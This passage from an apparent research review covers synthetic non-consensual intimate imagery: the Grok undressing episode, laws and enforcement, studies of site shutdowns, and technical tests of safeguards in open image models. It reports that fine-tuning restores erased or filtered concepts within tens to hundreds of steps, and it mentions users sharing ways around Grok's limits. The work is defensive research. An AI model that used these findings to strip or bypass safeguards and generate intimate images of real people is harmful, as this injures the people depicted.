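The largest known burst of sexualized images came directly from a company's own model, without a model hub or hobbyist involved. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of women on request to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed minors. Grok posted the results in public replies, so generating an image also published it.

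Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg estimate of more than 6,700 such images an hour from Grok. People posted 40.6 million pictures of every kind on Civitai over about two years, an average of some 2,200 an hour. The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because the Grok figure is a peak and the Civitai figure leaves out pictures that people didn't post. Still, Civitai, a hub for enthusiasts, took two years to build up its collection, while Grok reached this rate within days because millions of people were already using X.

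X restricted Grok in stages. On 9 January it limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, although journalists found that free users could still reach it through Grok's website and app. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month, and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether. X then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April investigation, both rejected requests to undress people.

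The restriction didn't yet cover every product other firms had built on the model. In the same round of tests, a chat app that passed its users' pictures to xAI returned a topless image. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and he tightened the app's settings.

We can't credit the regulators alone for the change. Senators and campaigners were pressing Apple and Google to drop X and Grok, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store. All of this pressure fell on one company, xAI, which was able to meet the demands. Thousands of people in a Telegram channel had been sharing ways around Grok's limits, but they were using xAI's computers and had no copy of the model to run themselves.

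### The rules on nudify tools

The European Union has moved from punishing individuals to also banning products. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish manipulated sexual images of someone without consent. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, an amendment to the AI Act, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, prohibits AI systems that are designed to make such images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

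The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave that date before the member states had formally adopted the package. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same date and reports that the package took effect on 27 July. Separate duties for high-risk AI systems apply later, from December 2027 and August 2028.

Stan reports the objection that a ban on apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. The clause about safeguards might cover an unfiltered Space, but a court may have to decide whether the hobbyist who wrote the Space or the company that runs it is responsible. American state laws differ in scope. Ding and colleagues point out that Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed for, while Arkansas's depends on whether someone used it to make a deepfake. A Minnesota law passed in May 2026 covers anyone who controls a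 website or program that digitally undresses people, but not the makers of the underlying models.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics faulted the Act for leaving it legal to make them. Parliament then made it an offence to create such an image, or to ask someone else to, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The app stores' rules, at least as written, are stricter than most of these laws. Google Play forbids apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke. Apple long relied on a general ban on offensive or "just plain creepy" material. In October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. San Francisco has gone to court to make both companies remove dozens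 of apps, which suggests the city sees enforcement as the main problem.

### Communities or companies

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) treats open-source face-swap models and nearly 200 nudifying programs as parts of one system. This makes sense from a victim's point of view, since the image does the same damage whoever supplied the tool, but who can switch the tool off matters a great deal to anyone planning a halt.

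Nobody can say exactly how much of the harm comes from each source, because downloads, video views, app installations and chatbot requests are different units. I think company-run services now produce most new synthetic NCII. They attract millions of visitors, and a customer needs only a photograph to use them. Medeiros and colleagues found that very few image requests on 4chan succeeded, so a customer who lost every app and website would have trouble getting the same thing from volunteers on enthusiasts' forums.

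The two sources also seem to harm different people. The models on Civitai and the videos on MrDeepFakes mostly depicted famous women, while very few of the requests Bouchaud and Semenzin logged concerned anyone recognizable. 4chan's communities are an exception, since Cui and colleagues estimate that more than half of the sexual items there showed non-celebrities.

It is less clear how much the companies depend on the communities. The Spaces on Hugging Face let people who couldn't install openly shared models use them, so volunteers and a company both contribute to the harm. But at least one app used Grok, which shows that an operator doesn't need open models if a commercial supplier is careless.

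Hugging Face, Apple and Google could therefore have removed much of what stayed available after the bans, and their own rules called for it. Counting everything that stayed available as proof that decentralized groups can't be stopped would overstate their resilience. But a service with an owner can still be hard to close. The network that WIRED exposed was a business with a registered company behind it, and it replaced its websites faster than a volunteer forum could have.

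## Before-and-after comparisons: did shutting a site reduce activity?

To judge whether closing a site worked, we need an estimate of what would have happened if it had stayed open. Activity on a surviving site may rise because people moved there, because new software made the images easier to produce, or because the site was growing anyway. We can't tell these explanations apart by counting posts alone, so researchers compare the affected forum with something the closure should not have changed.

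Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro made such a comparison for deepfake pornography. They treated two events as a single shock: the House of Representatives' vote for the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, which made the law almost certain, and the closure of MrDeepFakes on 5 May. They then followed 4chan's board for adult requests and two other sites for 23 weeks. They call these two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Activity on the three sites should have fallen below its expected level if the shock had frightened people off, and risen above it if people had moved there from MrDeepFakes.

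### How a synthetic control works

The expected level came from a synthetic control, a weighted mix of groups that the shock should not have affected. Here the groups were other sections of the same website, such as those for pictures from Instagram or OnlyFans. No single section behaves just like the deepfake section, but a mixture of several may come close. The method has four steps:

1. Count the weekly posts in the deepfake section and in each comparison section.
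2. Using only the weeks before the shock, give each comparison section a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A program picks the set whose weighted average best matches the deepfake section's own history.
3. Keep those weights and apply them to the weeks after the shock, to estimate what the deepfake section would have done without it.
4. Subtract the estimate from the real count.

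The gap in week t is Y_t − Σ w_j X_jt, where Y_t is the deepfake section's count, X_jt is the count in comparison section j, and w_j is that section's weight. For example, if two comparison sections with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 receive 2,000 and 1,000 posts in a later week, the estimate for the deepfake section is 1,700 posts. If it actually receives 2,400, the gap is 700.

A gap can also arise by chance, and a placebo test estimates how easily. The researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison section as if the shock had hit that section. They then divide each section's average squared gap after the shock by its average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that the mixture matched the section much more closely before the shock than after it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, its p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which means roughly that an unaffected section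 would rank first one time in 27. The p-value can therefore never be lower than one divided by the number of sections.

### What happened on the three sites

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
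| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

A new contributor here means anyone who had not posted in the previous two months. The gap in posts on Website A is about half the section's average weekly total over the study. It is about a third on 4chan and about a tenth in Website B's AI section.

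Website A gives the clearest measure of synthetic NCII, because its deepfake section accepts only pictures of real people who meet its standard of fame. Website B's "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist. Use of its "Fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like somebody else, didn't change significantly, and posts about celebrities may have fallen. Uploaders choose their own labels, so some may have avoided the more incriminating ones as the law approached. Either way, the rise on Website B is weak evidence of a rise in NCII.

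Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 posts that opened discussions on 4chan's board. They classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. But only about one post in twelve on the board opens a discussion, so the number of new requests must be much smaller than the 3,294 additional posts a week, which include replies and chatter.

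None of the seven measures of activity at the three other sites fell significantly within five months of the federal law and the loss of the best-known site.

### Whether the shock caused the rise

It is harder to say why activity rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write in places that the bill's passage "caused" increases, but the evidence better supports the more cautious wording in their abstract, that the shock "coincided with" activity spreading to other platforms.

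Posts on Website A began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, and they conclude that the main effect is robust. But the ratio used in the placebo test jumped from 79 to 635. Some of that jump is automatic, because the earlier date removes the first diverging weeks from the period that the synthetic control has to match. A jump is also what we would expect if the real break came in March, while MrDeepFakes was still open. Some users may have followed the bill and moved early. Matching usernames across the sites might have tested this, but the study used only totals.

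The 4chan result is hard to interpret because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Activity on both the request board and its synthetic control was still recovering until about 19 May, so the early weeks of the comparison partly measure how fast different boards recovered. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the p-value of 0.10 as significant because it is the lowest that ten boards can produce, but a test that cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 is too weak to settle the question.

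Better AI tools could have caused a rise on all three sites even without the shock. A new image model makes deepfakes easier to produce but doesn't affect a section that collects Instagram photographs, so a synthetic control built from such sections would attribute the tools' whole effect to the shock. This is a realistic worry, since Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of models of real people jumped in the month Flux came out. The timing on Website B also fits this explanation fairly well. Posts in the AI section dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply for a month. People looking for a replacement for MrDeepFakes would probably not have waited six weeks, since members of Reddit's banned forum found new channels the same day.

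Two other events could have distorted the comparison. Civitai banned models of real people in the same month that MrDeepFakes closed, so some newcomers may have come from Civitai. The Take It Down Act also covers real intimate images, and Website B's comparison sections include "Voyeur" and "Upskirt". If the law made people more careful about posting such pictures, the synthetic control would be too low and the gap too large.

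### Could MrDeepFakes' members account for the rise?

People moving from MrDeepFakes probably don't explain most of the rise on Website A. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts about 300 weeks after it opened, or roughly 160 a week. If that total covers the site's full seven years, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assume, the average is nearer 130. Even if posting had reached three times the higher average by the end, and all of it had moved to Website A, this would account for fewer than 500 of the 737.

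The number of contributors supports the same conclusion. An additional 111 new contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,550, more than the 1,880 people who had ever posted pictures or videos on MrDeepFakes. Some people are counted twice in the 2,550, because anyone who returns after stopping for two months counts as new. Others may have been MrDeepFakes viewers who had never posted before.

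Posts on the two sites differ. On MrDeepFakes, a post was usually a finished video. Across all of Website A, a post contains an average of nearly nine pictures, videos or links to files stored elsewhere, but it can contain just one. A former video maker who switched to still pictures could post much more often with less work. The calculation therefore supports the view that the activity was growing, but it does not show by how much.

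Nobody measured total activity across all sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that activity was redistributed. To show this, researchers would need to add up what disappeared with MrDeepFakes, what appeared on other websites, and what moved to private chat groups. They would also need to count viewers, because much of the harm to a victim comes from the size of the audience. The closure might have reduced viewing even while posting grew.

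### What happened after other bans on Reddit

Studies of other banned communities can help because some followed individual users or had better comparison groups. Most concern hateful speech, which needs no special software, so improving tools are less likely to distort the before-and-after comparison.

In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied two forums that Reddit banned in 2015, one that ridiculed fat people and one that attacked Black Americans. They matched every user of these forums with a similar Reddit user who had not posted there. After the ban, 21% of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Users who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but the difference between the two groups in how often they used hateful words shrank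 by 91% for the fat-shaming forum and 81% for the racist one.

Closing the forums probably caused some of that drop automatically, since the earlier figures seem to include posts in the banned forums. More impressively, the hate did not spread to the other Reddit forums where these users became more active. Reddit also closed copies of the banned forums before they could grow.

These results cover only Reddit, so a user who left for another site counts as inactive. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the fat-shaming forum's usernames, about 7% of its users, on Voat, a rival site with looser rules. The true share is probably higher because people can change their usernames. The researchers conclude that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem".

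Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit restricted or banned them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The team fitted trend lines to activity in the 120 days before and the 120 days after each move, then measured the gap between the lines at the move. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their previous average in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community.

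These percentages overstate the lasting loss of posts. They measure the drop at the time of the move, relative to where the earlier trend was heading. The totals that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give for the full 120 days look quite different:

| | Trump community | Incel community |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before the move | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts after the move | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
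| People posting before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting after | 38,510 | 2,270 |

After moving from Reddit to a separate website, the Trump community wrote only 10% fewer posts, although a burst of activity after the police killing of George Floyd inflated the later figure. The incel community wrote 15% more after its move, but it had been growing quickly on Reddit and might have written more still without the ban. Both communities lost most of their casual members. The number of people posting fell by about half in one and by seven-eighths in the other, and fewer newcomers joined each day.

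The average user who remained after the move posted more than the average user had on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this happened because the most committed people moved, not because the ban made them more active. They found 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels who kept the same username, and on average these people posted less after moving. The evidence is weaker for the incels, because seven-eighths of the people on their new site had no matching username on Reddit.

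### Kiwi Farms and services with paying customers

A group with its own website is harder to remove than a forum Reddit can delete, as several companies found when they tried to shut down the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the attempt. In September 2022, after a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from hostile traffic. DDoS-Guard, which had also protected MrDeepFakes, dropped Kiwi Farms two days later. Other suppliers followed, as did some of the large networks that carry internet traffic between countries.

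Kiwi Farms went silent for about a week in September and again in October. Its users gathered on Telegram during the outages and returned when the forum came back. Its operator, who had kept the data, built his own protection system and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. By the end of the year, posts and active users were at about half their previous level. Vu and colleagues found no significant rise in activity on the forum's main rival, so much of the missing activity may have stopped rather than moved elsewhere. But at some point after the study ended, activity on Kiwi Farms returned to its old level.

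Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because they seem to count everyone who had posted since 2013, and many casual users must have left years before the shutdown. The halving of daily activity is more reliable.

Businesses that sell attacks to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic also recovered quickly after police seized their sites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) studied an international police operation that began seizing these sites in December 2022. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. The second wave had almost no effect.

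Something similar happened in sex advertising. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a package of laws against sex trafficking. Craigslist then closed its personal advertisements, and the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest sex advertising site. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) found that these shutdowns had no effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. According to a summary of the paper on Eric Goldman's blog, *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), the number of advertisements recovered but was spread over more sites. Much of the trade moved to foreign sites that American customers could still reach.

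### Fewer people, but sometimes more extreme

A ban can shrink a group but leave its remaining members more dangerous. Researchers usually test for this with a program that scores how abusive each post is. In the Trump community, the share of abusive posts about its usual targets rose by 42% after the move, then began to decline slowly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant change among the incels. On Kiwi Farms, old members soon returned to their usual tone. New members were two to two-and-a-half times as abusive as before during the first fortnight, but they also became less abusive within weeks.

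Groups that moved to Voat changed more. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) reports much more abusive language in the new Voat forums than in the Reddit forums they replaced. How a group changes may depend as much on the site it moves to as on the group itself. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Voat was still very small when the fat-shaming forum arrived in 2015, whereas followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory found several established QAnon forums there in 2018.

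For deepfakes, the choice of victims is a better sign of extremity than abusive language. MrDeepFakes banned fakes of private individuals, as Website A does, but most requests on 4chan's board are for fakes of private individuals. If the closure of MrDeepFakes sent people to 4chan, it could have made the harm worse even if the number of images didn't grow. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro don't report whether the proportion of private victims changed after the closure.

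### When bans reduced activity

Bans worked best at reducing the number of people involved. On a popular platform, some people join a forum after coming across it while looking for something else, and a forum that moves to its own website loses most of these members. This reduction matters less for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) than it might seem, because a few productive people can supply a large audience. It matters more where a group depends on recruiting, or where each additional participant could do serious damage alone.

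Carrying on was much easier when an alternative already existed. Website A and Website B were already large when MrDeepFakes closed, so its members did not have to build a replacement. Backpage advertisers could likewise switch to foreign sites. The incels, by contrast, had to start a new website and persuade people to register.

Persistence also affected the results. Reddit kept closing copies of its banned forums, and they died out. The companies that dropped Kiwi Farms each acted once, under pressure from a campaign that soon ended, while the site's operator worked every day to keep it online. Vu and colleagues conclude that such an effort is unlikely to succeed unless somebody arrests, restrains or deters the people who maintain the site. MrDeepFakes is consistent with this, because it has not returned since its operators quit, although the activity has continued.

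Paying customers gave suppliers a reason to come back, but money can't be the only thing that makes a group resilient. Activity held up on the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed, where most of the material is free.

### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, three weeks into the period that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. It immediately became a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to. If the person shown is an adult, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was meant to, that what the image shows is not a matter of public concern, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed it in public or commercially. A synthetic image counts if a reasonable viewer would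 find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". It is unclear how courts will treat a realistic picture posted in a section called "Fakes".

The Act also requires websites to remove such images, a duty that took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. A victim must send a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known copies, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The duty covers sites and apps that mainly carry users' material, as well as services that regularly publish NCII. It does not cover broadband or email providers.

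Because the Act is about publishing images, it leaves out much of the activity that earlier sections described. It does not cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it. It also seems not to cover someone who trains a LoRA of a real woman, maintains face-swap software or runs a hub that stores models. It may not cover a person who asks strangers on 4chan to undress a classmate, unless the request includes an intimate image or a threat.

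Minnesota's 2026 law against nudification targets the tools directly, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, strongly dislikes nudification apps but argues that the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment. If courts agree, American legislators may have to write much narrower rules for software than for the images it produces.

### Enforcement since May 2026

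The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. Its chairman first wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, Discord and X, to remind them of the deadline. A week later, on 19 May, the agency began enforcement by opening a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests (FTC, 2026). It then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, as Newsroom America reported on 20 May. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, the FTC was still urging victims to report sites that failed to respond within 48 hours. Other agencies have used the Act more forcefully. In June, for example, they seized two deepfake domains.

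The removal duty will probably work best on sites that already cooperate. Website B keeps a list of more than 700 people and companies whose material it says it won't host. 4chan explains how to submit a request under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and its registration records point to Belize, so regulators may not be able to find the company to fine it.

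Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end in September 2025, more than seven months before the removal duty began. They measured the response to a new criminal law that few people had yet seen enforced, so their results don't show whether removals or seizures work. No later study seems to have measured this. Researchers could test whether the duty reduces NCII by checking whether activity falls on sites that comply relative to those that don't. They would also have to check whether the missing posts had moved to a site like Website A.

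## Technical tests: do safeguards in open image models last?

The Take It Down Act applies only once somebody has published an intimate image or threatened to. A developer can act earlier, by releasing a model that is bad at producing such images. This safeguard is easier to test than the effect of closing a site, because a researcher can download the model, train it further as someone misusing it would, and see what it produces.

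Many of these tests count how many training steps it takes to restore a blocked ability. The more steps it takes, the better the safeguard has held. In each step, a program shows the model a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers often block something harmless, such as a painter's style, and assume that the results would be much the same for sexual images.

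### Filters on finished pictures

An output filter, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the quality of the pictures it allows, though it blocks some harmless ones by mistake. But users of an open model can turn the filter off and get the blocked ability back without any training.

Filters work better when the model runs on the company's own computers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI launched four months earlier without publishing its weights. OpenAI said it filtered the training data, users' requests and the finished pictures, and it could suspend accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images from the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make NCII on a large scale. We can't tell how much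 the output filter contributed to that.

Controlling the computers that run an image model is of little use if the owner doesn't use that control. xAI itself was running Grok when users digitally undressed women with it, and only 3% of the Hugging Face tools that AI Forensics examined checked the finished picture.

### Removing material from the training data

Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, so anyone who wants to misuse it has to teach it the missing material first. But *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) notes that retraining from scratch is expensive and that unsafe concepts often survive the filter.

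*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful recent test. Child-safety groups recommend removing images of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. Stability AI had removed the sexual content instead, for the same reason. To avoid generating illegal images, the researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for the forbidden combination.

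The researchers first tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding pictures of children in a dataset. The best method found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a dataset of billions of pictures. They then trained models from scratch, with and without filtering, and had people judge the results.

They measure difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r at 0.2, for example, 14 attempts give a better than 95% chance. Filtering lowers r and so raises n, but not by much. Users of the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to succeed with high probability. After those models were trained further on 1,000 pictures of children, users needed about as many attempts as with the unfiltered model. Further training could restore the concept even after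 perfect filtering.

Filtering also damaged ordinary uses. The models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they produced fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". A more drastic filter can work better against people who only type requests. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier team that removed all people from the training data and then couldn't get the model to draw a person. Few users would want such a model, though.

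Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives open models "no protection". Kamachee and colleagues cite the same work and agree that enough training can always restore the ability that filtering removes, but say that filtering still makes misuse substantially harder. They disagree mainly about which misusers to count, because filtering does little against people willing to retrain a model but may stop others.

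### Why filtering seemed to work better in language models

Research on language models gives a much more encouraging result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology documents that could help someone plan an attack. Their stricter filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. The team measured no loss in unrelated abilities.

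The difference may be how hard the missing material is to replace. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxic language. They also expect good data to be an attacker's main bottleneck, since the substitute texts and their accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. Sexual pictures are common and free, so someone retraining an image model doesn't face that obstacle.

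The language-model result is disputed. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The filtered one relearned about as well as the unfiltered one, which suggests that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, with three repeats, so I treat the question as open.

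### Editing a concept out of a trained model

Editing a finished model is cheaper than training a new one on cleaner data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes three ways to remove a concept from a finished model. A developer can train the model a little further until it stops producing the concept, calculate a change to its weights directly, or leave the weights alone and steer the model while it generates an image. Steering is a poor safeguard for an open model, because whoever runs the model can leave the steering out.

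*VisualErase* (2026) reports that many editing methods redirect requests for the unwanted concept toward something else, some by altering the layers that connect words to visual features. A request for a nude might then produce a clothed person. This should stop people who only type requests, but the model may still contain most of what is needed to draw the original concept.

Tests of further training support that suspicion. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Van Gogh's style edited out and trained it on pictures in that style. They scored how well each new picture matched the prompt. By training step 100, the model again produced pictures in Van Gogh's style, even of subjects missing from the training pictures, such as cats. They conclude that, for an attacker, retraining the edited model was essentially the same as retraining an ordinary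 one.

A removed concept can also come back by accident. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which cars had been erased. After further training, it produced cars again when the researchers asked only for an airplane. In a test with ten erased celebrities, the measured resurgence was 12% after just 20 steps. Someone who adapts an edited model for a lawful purpose could therefore undo the edit without meaning to.

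Strong edits also tend to harm unrelated abilities. This is a particular problem with nudity, which is a much broader concept than one painter's style and overlaps with ordinary pictures of people. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) treats the breadth of the concept as one of the main ways editing methods differ.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Because edits wear off so quickly, some researchers try to make the relearning fail. In a common version, the developer simulates an attacker's training before release and adjusts the model so that such training works poorly. Lawful users should still be able to adapt the model to other subjects.

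Abdalla and colleagues' method, also called GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. One uses examples of the forbidden concept to increase the model's error and push its internal signals toward random noise. The other trains the model normally on safe examples to preserve everything else. Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected with GIFT produced nothing in Van Gogh's style until about step 600 of the attacker's training. After that, it could roughly reproduce the training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject.

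An earlier method, IMMA, left an attacker with only noise but badly damaged the model's pictures of unrelated safe subjects. With GIFT, a protected model's pictures of safe subjects scored about as well as those from an unprotected model. Kamachee and colleagues report that GIFT withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content.

These figures may be too optimistic, because attackers may not behave as the developer expected. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four resistance methods, including IMMA, and found that protection weakened substantially when attackers behaved unexpectedly, and in many cases nearly disappeared. They did not test GIFT, and their image-generation tests used painters' styles. The weakness extends beyond image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*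 (2026) criticises developers for training against too narrow a range of attacks, and adds that methods that survive repeated retraining usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Holding out for 600 steps instead of 100 is a smaller gain than it sounds, because popular ways of adapting an image model typically take less than an hour, according to Creţu and colleagues. They argue that adapting a secure open model to a forbidden use should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. None of the results for image models comes close. Only one person has to retrain the model, because anyone else can download the retrained version.

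### Which open video models people use

Laboratory tests can't measure how many people a safeguard deters. Kamachee and colleagues approached that question by looking at which video models people use for sexual material. They chose ten popular families of open models, based on Hugging Face downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each model's name on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models.

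For each place, they divided a model's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that the model turns up disproportionately in sexual material. These are the four models they single out, along with Mochi 1 for contrast:

| Model | Share of sexual results on Reddit | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and the archive | Ratio for videos on Civitai | Filtering of training data reported |
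|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure | None |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | No figure | None |

Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86% of the sexual results on Reddit. The evidence against the other two models is weaker because each has a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures. The figures are also rough. A footnote gives Wan's ratio on Reddit as 1.39 instead of 2.54, and a search result may be a complaint about a model rather than a video made with it.

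Kamachee and colleagues also assume that a model's overall sexual use indicates its use for NCII, partly because searching for NCII directly would raise legal and ethical problems. But Civitai had banned models of real people five months earlier, so much of the sexual material they counted there presumably showed invented people.

They then read what the ten developers had published about safeguards. None mentioned editing the model to remove its ability to generate sexual content, training it to resist tampering, or releasing it in stages. Five had licences that prohibited NCII. Much of the misuse involves training a model further, but no developer reported testing what its model could do after such training. The team wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing.

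The developers' reports give little support to the claim that safeguards explain the pattern of misuse, though a developer that reported no safeguards may still have used some. Alibaba said it had filtered Wan's training data, yet Wan is the only one of the ten models with a ratio above 1 on every measure. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet people seem to use that model very little for sexual material. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, as Kamachee and colleagues suspect, or people may choose whichever model makes the best video.

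### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The stronger evidence concerns still images, because Stability AI changed its filtering between releases, removing adult content for the 2.x models but not for 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues infer from later use that it stopped doing so for SDXL, released in July 2023, but the company's technical report doesn't say. They counted the adapted models of each generation on Civitai:

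| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per other model | Other models, implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 from 1.x to 2.x. Much of that drop reflects the general unpopularity of 2.x, which hardly anyone adapted for any purpose; the number of other models fell by a factor of about 80. Among models based on 2.x, the ratio of sexual models to others was a bit less than half what it had been for 1.x. The filter probably contributed to the unpopularity of 2.x by making it worse at drawing people.

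So a developer's choices at release clearly affect which model people misuse. The evidence that they affect the total amount of abuse is much weaker, since nobody has measured how many people gave up when 2.x didn't produce what they wanted. But sexual use is concentrated in a few models, which suggests that a handful of developers could have made a large difference by acting together.

### If one unguarded model can supply everyone

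Critics of safeguards argue that one company's safeguards are useless if another company releases a model without them, because everyone can use that model instead. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that safeguards deter people by adding effort, even if determined users can get around them. They note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. They also argue that early releases shape users' habits, because communities and tools develop around whichever model is available first.

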